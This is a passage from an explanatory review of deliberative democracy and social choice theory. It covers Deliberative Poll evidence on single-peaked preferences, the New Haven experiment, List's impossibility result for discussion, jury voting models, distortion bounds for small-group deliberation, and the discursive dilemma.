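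In Australia, S fell from 0.828 to 0.776. Before deliberation, the best line had a directly elected president in the middle, because few people ranked that option last. Over the weekend, the number of participants whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209, out of 343, and this became the middle option. S fell because more people ranked the new middle option last than had ranked the old one last. But 209 is a majority, so there could be no cycle at the top.

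### Agreement on favourites

If everyone came to want the same thing, S would rise to 1, so growing consensus alone might explain the increases. To check this, List and colleagues used an index of substantive agreement, which squares the share of people who put each option first and adds up the results. It is roughly the chance that two participants picked at random have the same favourite.

The index rose on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell by 0.046. Revenue sharing is again the clearest case. Support for local control shrank and support for voluntary agreements grew, but participants' favourites were about as scattered as before. The index fell from 0.318 to 0.308 while S jumped, as one would expect from List's distinction between substantive agreement and meta-agreement.

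List and colleagues also remark that the more participants disagreed, the more they agreed on what the disagreement was about. They base this on a correlation of only −0.31 across thirteen cases, which could easily be due to chance. The weaker conclusion, that consensus does not explain the rise in S, is well supported.

### Who changed most

For ten of the issues, the questionnaires contained enough factual questions to measure what participants knew. The average score rose by about 22 points out of 100. List and colleagues then split each sample as evenly as they could by knowledge at the end of the weekend, and calculated S for each part. They used final knowledge because people who start with high scores have little room to show what they have learned, but using the gain in knowledge gave essentially the same results.

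On average, S rose by 0.147 among the better-informed participants and by 0.052 among the others. The better informed had the larger change on all ten issues. On the three salient issues, S rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the others, which is why the average change on those issues was nearly zero.

S fell among the less informed partly because of how it is calculated. It uses whichever line fits the most people at the time, and that line can change. Less-informed Australians had moved only part of the way from one common ordering to another. Their S dropped from 0.860 to 0.682, but the share who fitted the new line, with the appointed president in the middle, rose from 36% to 68%.

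People who know more at the end of a weekend may also differ from the others in education or interest in politics, so it would take an experiment, rather than these comparisons, to establish that learning caused the change.

### The New Haven experiment

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised experiment within the New Haven poll. The organisers randomly assigned the sixteen small groups to two schedules. Eight groups, with 64 people in total, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight, with 68 people, took the topics in the opposite order. Everyone returned to both topics on Sunday. Participants answered the same questions in an initial telephone interview, after the first session and at the end.

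The middle questionnaire is the important one. By then everyone had received the briefing, had time to talk to friends and family, and spent a morning deliberating with strangers. The two sets of groups differed only in which topic they had deliberated on. These are the values of S:

| Topic | Order of discussion | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Revenue sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
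| Revenue sharing | Airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport | Revenue sharing first | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Airport | Airport first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

S on revenue sharing rose by 0.31 among people who had just discussed it and by 0.07 among people who had discussed the airport. When the groups that began with the airport turned to revenue sharing, their S rose by 0.21, while S in the other groups barely changed. Knowledge followed the same pattern. In the first interval, correct answers about revenue sharing rose from 24% to 64% in the groups that began with that topic and from 27% to 34% in the others.

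This is the best evidence that deliberating on a topic makes preferences about it more orderly, because a news story or the experience of a civic weekend would have affected both sets of groups. However, the experiment is small. Farrar and colleagues bootstrapped the standard errors by repeatedly resampling the participants, and found them to be around 0.06 for each of the four values behind the first comparison. If those values are independent, the gap of 0.24 between the two increases is about two standard errors. Resampling individuals also ignores the influence that members of the same small group have on one another, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

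The experiment found little or no effect on the airport issue. In the first interval, S rose more among people who were discussing something else than among those discussing the airport. Farrar and colleagues attributed this to the airport issue's greater salience. In the year before the poll, the area's main daily newspaper had run 74 articles about expanding the airport and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

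Each session combined a small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to other citizens from that of listening to experts. The participants were also unusually well educated. A third had been to graduate school, compared with 12% of the local voting population. If better-informed people respond more, the same weekend might have had a smaller effect on a representative group.

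### No cycle to remove

All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner before anyone deliberated. No group in the study had a cycle at the top of its ranking, so deliberation can't have removed one. Mackie would have predicted much the same result.

List and colleagues accept that cycles may be rare. They claim that deliberation offers "robust protection", meaning that it would prevent cycles across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that did not arise. It is reasonable to want such protection even if cycles are rare. But it is hard to say how much protection an increase of 0.1 in S provides, because the simulations that connect S to cycles start from random rankings. This "impartial culture" assumption makes cycles look more common than they are in real elections.

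Deliberation had a more visible effect on which option won than on S. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues. In the poll for the Texas company SWEPCO, for example, it changed from wind and solar power to conservation.

List and colleagues argue that an issue can be important without being salient. How Texas generates its electricity matters a great deal, though few people outside the industry had thought about it. In their view, then, an effect confined to less salient issues does not confirm Riker's claim that discussion might give voters a common dimension only on minor issues.

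### Problems with the comparison

Nine of the ten less salient issues concern electricity in Texas, and the tenth is revenue sharing in New Haven. The six electricity polls had similar questions and sponsors, and three of them supply two issues each. The comparison between low and high salience is therefore largely between electricity planning and a group of three issues, two constitutional questions and an airport.

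The number of options also varied with salience. All three salient issues had three options, while the others had four or five, which gave S more room to rise. To allow for this, List and colleagues recalculated S as a fraction of the distance between its minimum and 1. The average changes were then 0.212 for low salience, 0.149 for moderate and −0.014 for high, so S still rose more on the less salient issues.

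The explanation for this pattern has weaker support. If earlier public debate had already made preferences more orderly, the salient issues should have started much closer to single-peakedness than the low-salience ones. On the adjusted scale, the salient issues started at 0.268, only slightly higher than the low-salience issues at 0.229. The British monarchy fits the explanation especially poorly. S began there at 0.651, slightly below the minimum for strict rankings because some participants were indifferent between options, and ended at 0.647. Preferences had ample room to become more orderly but did not. Farrar and colleagues also mention that poor public debate can entrench people in views that a weekend is too short to change, which would fit the British case better.

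The standard errors are rough too. Nobody knows how S varies from sample to sample, because the sample also determines which line fits best. List and colleagues estimated the errors as if the line were fixed. On that basis, nine of the thirteen changes would be statistically significant, all of them increases on the less salient issues. List and colleagues also made a cautious assumption about how S before and after deliberation are related, which may have inflated the errors.

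Some of the increase in Texas may come from people who had no clear ranking at first. In the SWEPCO poll, 149 of the 232 participants had a single favourite among the energy policies before the weekend, and 224 did afterwards. About 94 people fitted the best line before and 129 after, so S rose from 0.405 to 0.556. As a share of the people with a favourite, however, that is a fall from 63% to 58%. The same calculation removes the rise on three of the other Texas policy issues but leaves a rise on the remaining six less salient issues, including a large one on revenue sharing. The calculation is only a rough check, since someone torn between two neighbouring options may still fit a line. Helping people form a view is a good result for a Deliberative Poll, but it differs from bringing people with existing views onto a common line.

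### Learning or copying?

Aldred suggested that participants might simply copy the rankings of politicians they trust, which could raise S without much thought. List and colleagues reply that participants learned a great deal and that S rose most among those who knew most.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because people can follow a party's position on the monarchy only if they know what it is. The better-informed participants may have thought harder, or they may have been better at picking up party cues.

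Revenue sharing in New Haven is a better case against copying, because the newspaper had covered it so little that few people can have known any politician's position on it. But participants could have taken the ordering of the options from the briefing or the experts. The questionnaire also listed the four options in order, from local control to compulsory sharing. The list can't by itself explain the increase in S, because participants had heard the same options in the first interview, when S was only 0.515.

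Farrar and colleagues allow that participants may have copied one another, influenced one another or worked out the same ordering independently, but their data can't separate these explanations. A rise in S is therefore not direct evidence of meta-agreement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) makes a similar point about other summary measures of opinion, which can show the same overall shift whether people conform or revise their views in response to arguments. To find out whether participants had reached a meta-agreement, researchers would have to ask them to place the options on a line themselves and explain what its two ends meant.

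### The lack of a repeat study

No one seems to have published a repeat of the thirteen-issue comparison using later polls. The New Haven experiment doesn't count as one because its participants provided the data for two of the thirteen issues, and because the two studies share several authors, some of whom helped develop Deliberative Polling.

One obstacle is how organisers write their questionnaires. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, points out that America in One Room did not collect full rankings. Researchers could turn its ratings into rankings, but many of the proposals were not alternatives to one another. A person can support both a higher minimum wage and bonds for newborns, so it makes little sense to order the two along a line.

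Sahrani used simulations instead, but not all simulations favour deliberation. In Rafiee Rad and Roy's, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. A new test with real people would cost very little, because the organisers of a poll would only have to add one question, before and after the event, asking participants to rank the main options on an issue.

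## What do formal models say discussion can and cannot do?

The surveys before and after a Deliberative Poll record people's rankings at each point, but not how those rankings changed. Theorists try to model that change by assuming some way in which people respond to each other and working out the consequences. These models cannot establish how real people behave, but they can show which of the things people hope discussion will achieve are compatible, and which ways of responding to others would make a group's preferences more or less orderly.

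### Discussing one comparison at a time

Arrow asked which rules can turn everyone's rankings into a group ranking. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, asked a similar question about discussion. He treats a discussion as a function from the rankings people hold beforehand to the rankings they hold afterwards. Such a function could represent reasoned argument, but it could equally represent propaganda, or a roomful of people copying a charismatic speaker. List then considers five conditions that one might expect a discussion to meet. They cover judgements of many kinds, and for rankings they come to this:

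| Condition | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | People can start from any profile of complete rankings without cycles. |
| Rational co-domain | Everyone ends with a complete ranking without cycles. |
| Consensus preservation | If everyone starts with the same ranking of all the options, nobody changes it. |
| Minimal relevance | For each person, there is at least one case in which starting with a different ranking would have led to a different final ranking. |
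| Independence | Where a person ends up on x against y depends only on how the group's members compared x and y at the start. |

With three or more options, only one function meets all five conditions, and under that function nobody ever changes their mind.

One alternative is for each resident of the town to adopt the majority's preference on each pair of power sources. With the original three blocs, majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. Every resident would then hold all three preferences, which form a Condorcet cycle, so this alternative violates rational co-domain.

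The general proof uses Arrow's theorem. The way one resident, Ann, gets her final ranking from everyone's starting rankings is an aggregation rule, because it turns a profile into a single ranking. This rule meets the Pareto principle. If everyone starts by preferring coal to gas, then by independence Ann's final view of that pair is the same as if everyone had started with one identical ranking that put coal above gas, and in that case she would have kept that ranking. So the rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, and there must be one person whose starting ranking Ann always adopts. If that person were anyone but Ann, her own starting ranking would never affect her final one, which minimal relevance excludes. Ann therefore keeps her starting ranking, and the same argument applies to everyone else.

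### The price of changing minds

People do change their minds in Deliberative Polls, so real discussions must break at least one of the conditions. List considers each condition and finds most of them hard to give up. Without universal domain, people could safely defer to the majority if their preferences were single-peaked before the discussion. But discussion was meant to create single-peaked preferences, and this solution assumes them from the start. If people may end with incomplete rankings, each person keeps only the opinions that everyone in some fixed group of peers already shares, so people can lose opinions but never gain new ones. Without minimal relevance, each person may copy an opinion leader, which makes sense only if the leader is an expert. List sees little to gain from dropping consensus preservation because it is such a mild condition.

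That leaves independence, which is also the least plausible as a description of good discussion. What someone learns about wind power may be a good reason to reconsider coal and gas. List compares this to Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine's view that scientists can test a hypothesis only together with many others.

If independence is dropped, people may gain by misrepresenting their views. Suppose the town discusses coal against gas and then gas against wind. Everyone adopts the majority view each time and infers from the two results how coal compares with wind. The original three blocs would all end up ranking coal first, gas second and wind third. This consensus has no cycle, but its first choice is the gas bloc's last. The gas bloc would have done better to pretend that it preferred wind to gas. There would then have seemed to be majorities for coal over gas and for wind over gas, which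 would have left coal against wind undecided. Since most people prefer wind to coal, the town would have united behind wind, the gas bloc's second choice.

The order of discussion also matters. If the town compared gas with wind first and then wind with coal, everyone would end up ranking gas first. So whoever planned the weekend would have the same power as the council member who wrote the voting agenda.

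List concludes that a discussion in general either fails to change minds or gives people opportunities to manipulate it. Failing to change minds is the worse problem because it makes the discussion pointless, whereas a discussion that people could manipulate may still go well if they don't know how to manipulate it or don't want to.

Without the independence condition, List can describe a discussion that leads to single-peaked preferences. The group first finds the line that fits the most people's rankings. Everyone whose ranking doesn't fit then adopts the closest one that does, meaning the one that orders the fewest pairs of options differently from their own. Nine of the ten residents in the previous section already fitted the line with gas in the middle. The tenth ranked wind first, coal second and gas last, and would only have to swap coal and gas.

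As far as List knew, this was the first formal model of how discussion could produce meta-agreement. However, it makes everyone's preferences fit the line by construction, while in the Deliberative Polls the share who fitted rose by about a tenth on average. It also doesn't explain why the tenth resident should give way to the other nine. No function of this kind includes reasons, so two speakers with the same ranking have the same effect on their listeners, even if one has an excellent argument and the other has none.

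### Why a juror might vote against the evidence

List's function takes people's opinions as given and leaves open whether they would express them honestly. Game theorists have studied that problem mainly through juries.

Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of twelve jurors privately notices one clue, which points to the truth 70% of the time. Each juror wants to convict only if they are at least 90% sure of guilt. The court convicts only if all twelve vote to convict.

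If the other jurors vote as their clues suggest, a juror whose clue points to innocence should still vote to convict. A single vote to acquit frees the defendant, so this juror's vote matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict. In that case, eleven clues point to guilt and one to innocence. The clue for innocence cancels out one of the clues for guilt, and each of the remaining ten multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, so the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to 1.

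But if everyone reasoned this way, all twelve would vote to convict whatever they had seen, and the votes would contain no information. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy, jurors whose clue points to innocence vote to convict slightly less than half the time. The chances of conviction are then as follows:

| What the jurors do | A guilty defendant | An innocent defendant |
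|---|---|---|
| Each votes according to their own clue | 1.4% | 0.00005% |
| They vote strategically without talking | 14% | 0.5% |
| They share their clues honestly and then vote | 72% | 0.9% |

Strategic voting here raises an innocent defendant's risk of conviction from about one in two million to one in 200, even though people usually defend the unanimity requirement as a protection for the innocent. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this kind of argument against unanimous verdicts in 1998. There is some evidence that people vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a similar problem in a laboratory, and under the unanimity rule many of them voted for the equivalent of conviction although their private information pointed to innocence. Feddersen, however, describes the model in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the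 Jury Vote* as "not a claim about how people actually reason". He has warned against abolishing unanimous verdicts on the basis of it, partly because its jurors never talk to each other.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds a non-binding straw poll before the jurors' real vote. If all twelve jurors in the example report their clues honestly, they will agree to convict when at least eight clues point to guilt, because eight against four makes guilt about 97% likely, while seven against five makes it only 84% likely. No juror has a reason to lie, because a false report could only lead the others to a verdict that the liar would also think wrong. The straw poll raises the chance of convicting a guilty defendant from 14% to 72%. An innocent defendant is also more likely to be convicted, but the share of convicted defendants who are innocent falls from about 3.5% to 1.3%.

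### When jurors want different things

Honest sharing works in this example because all the jurors have the same standard of proof. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen 2005) shows how it can fail when standards differ. Two of the paper's three jurors are cautious and would convict only if all three clues pointed to guilt. The third is harsh and would convict if even one did.

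Suppose the harsh juror's clue points to innocence and the cautious jurors report theirs honestly. The harsh juror's report can change the verdict only if both of the other clues point to guilt. The harsh juror would then want a conviction, and could get one only by claiming that the third clue also points to guilt. The cautious jurors can work this out, so they have no reason to believe the claim. Coughlan proved that no voting rule makes full information sharing possible when jurors have different standards and know each other's standards.

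Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that under majority rule, not knowing each other's standards can help keep jurors honest. A harsh juror who lies might still persuade two cautious jurors to convict. But if the other two are also harsh and both have clues that point to innocence, the lie would make them convict a defendant whom even a harsh juror would acquit. The more reliable the clues are, the more likely the other jurors saw what this one saw, and the riskier it is to lie. If clues are right 70% of the time, honesty is an equilibrium when each juror's chance of being cautious is between 43% and 57%. If they are right 90% of the time, the range widens to between 26% and 74%.

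The unanimity rule removes this risk, because a harsh juror whose lie backfires can still block the conviction. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full sharing is an equilibrium under this rule only if committee members would always agree on the verdict once they had all the information.

These results go against the common ideas that a group will talk more frankly if it has to reach unanimity, and that people should declare their biases before they speak. In this model, declaring biases can remove the uncertainty that kept people honest. But with clues that are right 70% of the time, the case against declaring biases depends on the jurors being almost evenly divided between cautious and harsh. The model also assumes that nobody can check what anyone says. Mathis (2011) extended it to let people present verifiable evidence, which would matter in the example because the harsh juror has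 no third incriminating clue to show.

Participants in a Deliberative Poll have less reason than these jurors to mislead each other, since they seldom decide anything directly and much of their information comes from a shared briefing. But even an honest discussion can make a group less accurate. Cozic and Roy (2024), introducing a journal issue on deliberation and aggregation, describe simulations by Hendrik Siebe in which individuals became more accurate but the group became less so. A simple case shows how this can happen. If eleven people each have an independent 70% chance of answering correctly, their majority is right 92% of the time. If one of them is instead right 80% of the time and the rest all adopt that person's opinion, the others become more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

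The jury models also treat discussion only as a way to pool information. In one of the papers that Cozic and Roy introduce, Daniel Hoek and Richard Bradley argue that much of the value of discussion lies in the questions people raise. A juror who asks whether the witness could have seen the door from the street provides no new clue, but may change how the other jurors interpret the clues they have.

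### Simulated listeners

Rafiee Rad and Roy simulated many discussions by computer. The participants have no secrets and no reason to lie, and they take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts a ranking as close as possible to both their own and the speaker's. A weight represents listeners' bias towards their own opinion, and strongly biased listeners stay near where they started. The simulations used several ways of measuring the distance between rankings.

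They also let participants be indifferent between options. This is realistic, and it matters for a model of compromise, because the halfway point between preferring coal to gas and preferring gas to coal is to think them equally good. But indifference creates a problem for the argument that meta-agreement prevents cycles. Here are nine people choosing a power source:

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
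| coal first, gas and wind tied | 4 |
| gas first, wind second, coal last | 3 |
| wind first, gas and coal tied | 2 |

If we line the options up as coal, gas, wind, nobody ranks gas below both of the others. Yet majority voting produces a cycle, in which coal beats gas by four votes to three, gas beats wind by three to two, and wind beats coal by five to four. To exclude such cycles, preferences have to be "single-plateaued". This means that people may have several favourites next to each other on the line, but on either side of these they must like each further option strictly less than the one before.

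Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that the usual explanation, in which meta-agreement produces single-peaked preferences, does not extend to single-plateaued ones. For example, the four coal supporters may agree with everyone else about what the dispute is and where the options lie, but not care which of two unwanted power stations the town builds.

In the simulations, discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, whether or not the participants had reached a meta-agreement. This suggests that repeated compromise can produce much of this effect on its own. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them.

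A small concession can create a cycle, so people who barely listen could do more harm than people who don't listen at all. After its weekend of talk, the town had a wind bloc that ranked gas second and coal last. If that bloc moved one step towards the coal bloc by swapping its last two choices, while the other blocs kept their rankings, the original cycle would return. This matters for real groups because people with strong views seldom give up more than a little at a time.

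In a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Sahrani replicated some of these results and confirmed that the model can bring preferences closer to single-peakedness. But Sahrani points out that participants could gain by announcing false rankings and that the model contains no meta-agreement. Participants adjust only their rankings, never their understanding of the options.

Sahrani therefore based a different model on one the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of everybody's, weighted by trust. Someone who rates a policy at 2 out of 10, and gives a quarter of the weight to a neighbour who rates it at 10 and the rest to their own rating, moves to 4. Sahrani's simulated voters average both their views on policies and their beliefs about where each candidate stands on them. Two voters can then disagree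 about a candidate because they want different policies or because they expect the candidate to do different things, and discussion can reduce both kinds of disagreement.

Sahrani calibrated the model with participants' policy scores from America in One Room. The simulations fitted the observed changes better when trust depended on ego than when it depended on knowledge, so the best-informed people may not have been the most persuasive. A stronger bias towards one's own opinion slowed the changes and kept the group from converging on a single view. When Sahrani added the beliefs about candidates, discussion reduced the number of cycles and brought preferences closer to single-peakedness.

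The Dallas data support only part of this. The model can reproduce some of the movement in participants' policy scores, but the data can't confirm what the model implies about cycles, because participants never ranked candidates or competing policies. Even the finding about trust is indirect, since Sahrani inferred who influenced whom from the scores before and after the weekend. Sahrani also proved that finding trust weights to match a group's opinions is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

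### How far from the best option?

A group can avoid a cycle and still make a bad choice. A newer line of research measures how bad that choice can be. It places voters and options in an imaginary space where each voter prefers nearer options, and measures how bad an option is for a voter by the distance between them. The best option is the one with the smallest total distance from all voters. A voting rule uses only the voters' rankings, not the distances. Its "metric distortion" is the total distance to the option it chooses divided by the total distance to the best option, in the worst case that fits the rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always chose a best option.

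An example shows why rankings alone fall short. A town can build a clinic at one of two sites, 2 km apart. A hundred voters live at the western site and another hundred live just east of the midpoint, so the vote is tied. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of the east, the voters' distances to the clinic add up to about 300 km, three times the total for the western site. A rule that broke the tie in favour of the west would do just as badly in the mirror-image town, where the ballots look the same. So no rule that avoids chance can guarantee a distortion below 3, and the best such rules achieve exactly 3. Rules that use chance can do better on average, but none can guarantee less than 2.11.

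Now suppose people talk in pairs, each with one voter who lives at the western site and one who lives halfway between the sites. Each pair's combined distance is 1 km to the western site and 3 km to the eastern one, so every pair picks the west if its members choose what is best for them jointly. The discussion has revealed how strongly people feel, information that Sen thought Arrow's framework left out.

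Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, worked out how much this can achieve. In their scheme, randomly chosen groups of a fixed size each discuss two options and pick one. Copeland's rule, which favours the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, then combines the results. They considered two assumptions about how a group decides. In one, it picks the option with the smaller total distance to its members. In the other, it may pick either option, and the chance of each depends on how strongly the members who prefer it feel. These are the highest distortions that the scheme can produce, according to their proofs:

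| Size of group | Group picks the nearer option | Group picks by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.41 | 3.35 |
| Three | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| Four | no separate figure | 1.91 |
| Limit for voting without discussion | 3 | 2.11 |

Groups of three are enough to bring distortion below the limit of 3, and groups of four are enough to bring it below 2.11. As groups get larger, distortion approaches 1, and the group size needed for a given level of quality doesn't depend on the number of options. Pairs do worse than the best voting rules, partly because Copeland's rule, whose distortion can reach 5 without any discussion, is a poor starting point.

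The scheme depends on each group comparing only two options. Suppose instead that groups could choose any option, and that every possible group had a project 1 km from its own members and 3 km from everyone else, while one compromise was just over 1 km from everybody. Each group would pick its own project, and whichever project won would be 3 km from nearly everyone. Small groups that set their own agendas can therefore all pass over an option that would suit the whole population.

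*Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) improved the result for pairs. For every two options, its method matches as many voters as possible with someone who disagrees, lets each pair choose jointly, and combines these choices with the ordinary votes. This guarantees a distortion of at most 3. Without discussion, rules that use only head-to-head votes cannot guarantee less than 3.11, so talking in pairs improves them, but only to the level of the best rules of other kinds. The benefit is clearer with just two options, as with the clinic, because the guarantee falls from 3 to 2. In a large electorate, hardly anyone would need more than one conversation.

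These guarantees depend on a very simplified model of discussion. Munagala and colleagues assume that talking does not change anyone's preferences, whereas the purpose of Deliberative Polls is to find out how it does. The models also assume that people truthfully reveal how much they care. A voter who lives halfway between the sites could win the argument by claiming to live next door to the eastern one. The models also count a distance of 1 km the same for a healthy adult as for someone who can barely walk. The theorems show how useful it would be for a group to know how strongly its members feel, but they do not show that the group would learn this through discussion.

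### Starting from a draft

Many groups start from an existing policy or a draft, and people tend to stay close to it. In *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, Tu and Goel (2026) asked whether this tendency, which psychologists call anchoring, makes the outcome worse. In their model, the options lie on a line, and in each round two randomly chosen people bargain over the current proposal. Each person first shifts their demand a fixed fraction of the way from their preferred option to that proposal. The new proposal is the median of the old one and the two shifted demands.

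Suppose the current proposal is a tax rate of 20%, and the two people want 30% and 40%. Without anchoring, they settle on 30%. If anchoring moves each of them halfway towards the proposal, they ask for 25% and 30%, and settle on 25%.

Tu and Goel proved that stronger anchoring slows the process but never makes its long-run results worse on average, and often makes them better. This is because any two people may be unrepresentative, and anchoring limits how far they can move the proposal. If people's favourite positions are spread evenly along the line, the long-run distortion is about 1.14 without anchoring and at most 1.06 when people move halfway towards the draft. The worst-case long-run distortion is about 1.21, however strong the anchoring is.

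The delay can be long. Suppose two groups have the same mix of views but start from drafts at opposite ends of the line. Without anchoring, seven rounds are always enough to bring their proposals, on average, within 1% of the line's length of each other. If people move nine tenths of the way towards the draft, the same guarantee takes 90 rounds. A committee that meets only a handful of times won't get the long-run benefit, and whoever wrote its first draft will have a large influence on the result.

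The model also assumes that people's preferences don't change and are already single-peaked along one dimension. On that dimension, the median of everyone's favourite positions has the smallest total distance to those positions, so Moulin's median vote would find the best option at once. Bargaining in pairs has the advantage that nobody needs to collect everyone's position, but in this setting it cannot produce a better outcome than the vote.

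## Should a deliberating group vote on its reasons or on its conclusions?

The bargainers in Tu and Goel's model only have to settle on a tax rate. Most real discussions also cover the reasons for a decision, so people form linked judgments as well as preferences. A resident of the town might judge that its gas would come from abroad, that the town shouldn't depend on imports, and that it therefore shouldn't build a gas plant. A group that wants to give reasons for its decisions has to combine its members' judgments on all such points. This can go wrong even when there is only one yes-or-no decision and therefore no possibility of a cycle.

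The standard example comes from the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach a contract of that kind.

| | Valid contract? | Conduct in breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
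| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the court votes on liability, but loses if it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) called it the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that decides on the basis of reasons.

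Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions can give different results even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers in an employee-owned company who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise would pass by two votes to one, so voting on the premises would commit the company to a sacrifice that nobody supports.

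### How common is the conflict?

List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* compares how often the dilemma and Condorcet cycles occur. If people judged two premises by tossing coins, about a quarter of large groups would accept both premises. But only about a quarter of the members would accept the conclusion, so it would nearly always lose a direct vote. Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions would then give different results about 25% of the time, while cycles among three options would occur nearly 9% of the time under a similar assumption.

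The problem remains despite Mackie's objection to such random models. Suppose 60% of a large group accept each of two premises, and their views on the two are unrelated. Then only 36% accept both, so the group accepts each premise but rejects the conclusion. For two such premises, this conflict becomes almost certain in large groups whenever support for each lies between 50% and about 71%. It disappears if mostly the same people accept both premises, as they might when a dispute follows party lines.

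It also occurs outside textbooks. The legal scholar David Cohen identified eleven US Supreme Court decisions before 2010 that followed a similar pattern. In each, the Court held that a precedent was good law and that it applied to the case, but declined to uphold it.

### An impossibility theorem for judgments

List and Pettit asked whether any other rule would avoid the problem. They wanted the group's judgments to be as orderly as those of a rational person. The group should take a position on every proposition, never accept both a proposition and its negation, and accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted. They also set three conditions on the rule:

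| Condition | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments. |
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who holds which judgments. |
| Systematicity | The rule treats all propositions alike, and the result on each depends only on people's judgments of that proposition. |

List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all these demands if a group has to judge two separate propositions and their combination.

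The contract case shows why. Exactly two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that the conduct was in breach, and two accept that these are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court must treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, rejecting the last means accepting that there was both a contract and a breach, which contradicts its rejection of the first two. A similar argument works for groups of other sizes.

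The result resembles Arrow's theorem, and one can treat a ranking as a set of linked judgments, such as "coal is better than gas". But systematicity is a strong condition, and List and Pettit admit it is more controversial than the other two. Voting on premises violates it, because the group decides premises by majority and conclusions by logic. Voting only on the conclusion also avoids the theorem, but by leaving the group with no official view of the premises.

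### Which vote is more likely to be right?

List shows that a large group should vote on the premises when they are easier to judge than the conclusion. Suppose each judge has a 65% chance of being right about each of two premises, independently of the other judges and of the other premise. If the defendant is liable, meaning both premises are true, each judge has only a 42% chance of accepting both. A large court would then almost always reach the wrong verdict by voting on liability and the right one by voting on the premises.

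But sometimes people can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. Suppose a hundred engineers have to decide whether a space shuttle is safe. It is safe only if all three of its main components work. Sixty engineers think there is a fault, but they divide equally over which component has it, so each component passes by 80 votes to 20. If the engineers voted on the premises, they would declare the shuttle safe although most of them think it isn't.

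The choice also depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose three judges each think a defendant committed a different crime. All three want a prison sentence, but each charge has only one judge's support. List would have the court vote on the charges, to protect the defendant from a wrongful conviction. Now suppose the judges are considering three possible flaws in a trial, any of which would justify a retrial, and each judge finds a different flaw. List would then favour a direct vote on the retrial, again to protect the defendant.

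Voting on premises gives people more reason to misreport their judgments than voting on conclusions does. In the contract case, judge 1 could prevent a finding of liability by pretending to believe the contract was invalid. If everyone cares only about the outcome and votes accordingly, the two methods always produce the same decision. Voting on premises therefore makes a difference only if some people care about getting the reasons right. List suggests that public deliberation might make people care more about the reasons, but he calls the idea speculation.

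### Pettit's case for voting on premises

Pettit argues from the position of people subject to a group's decisions. In his republican theory, people are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A government has to interfere, so citizens must be able to ask for its reasons and challenge them. They can do this only if the decisions depend on those reasons. If a court finds a valid contract and a breach but lets the defendant off, there is no point in disputing either finding, because neither determined the outcome.

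One could answer that judges can publish separate opinions, and often do. Pettit replies that the group lasts when its members change, and that many groups are too large for anyone to question each member. He adds that people can more easily hide a prejudice when they vote only on the conclusion.

Pettit's argument suits courts, promotion committees and other bodies that have to apply set criteria. He concedes that a whole electorate could rarely agree on the premises. But he argues that even a group without agreed premises will face the dilemma over time, because its past decisions act as premises for later ones. If a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, it can't treat the rest of the budget as an open question in September.

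The retrial example is a problem for Pettit. In a version he takes from Kornhauser and Sager, one judge thinks that the original trial used inadmissible evidence, another that the police forced a confession, and a third that neither happened. Either flaw would justify a retrial, so two judges favour a retrial, but the judges reject each flaw by two votes to one. Pettit suggests that the court could revise one of its findings, treat the two flaws as a single question, or dismiss a flaw only if all the judges reject it. These changes are sensible, but a court that makes them because it dislikes the result has let the conclusion determine its reasons.

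### Agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on theory

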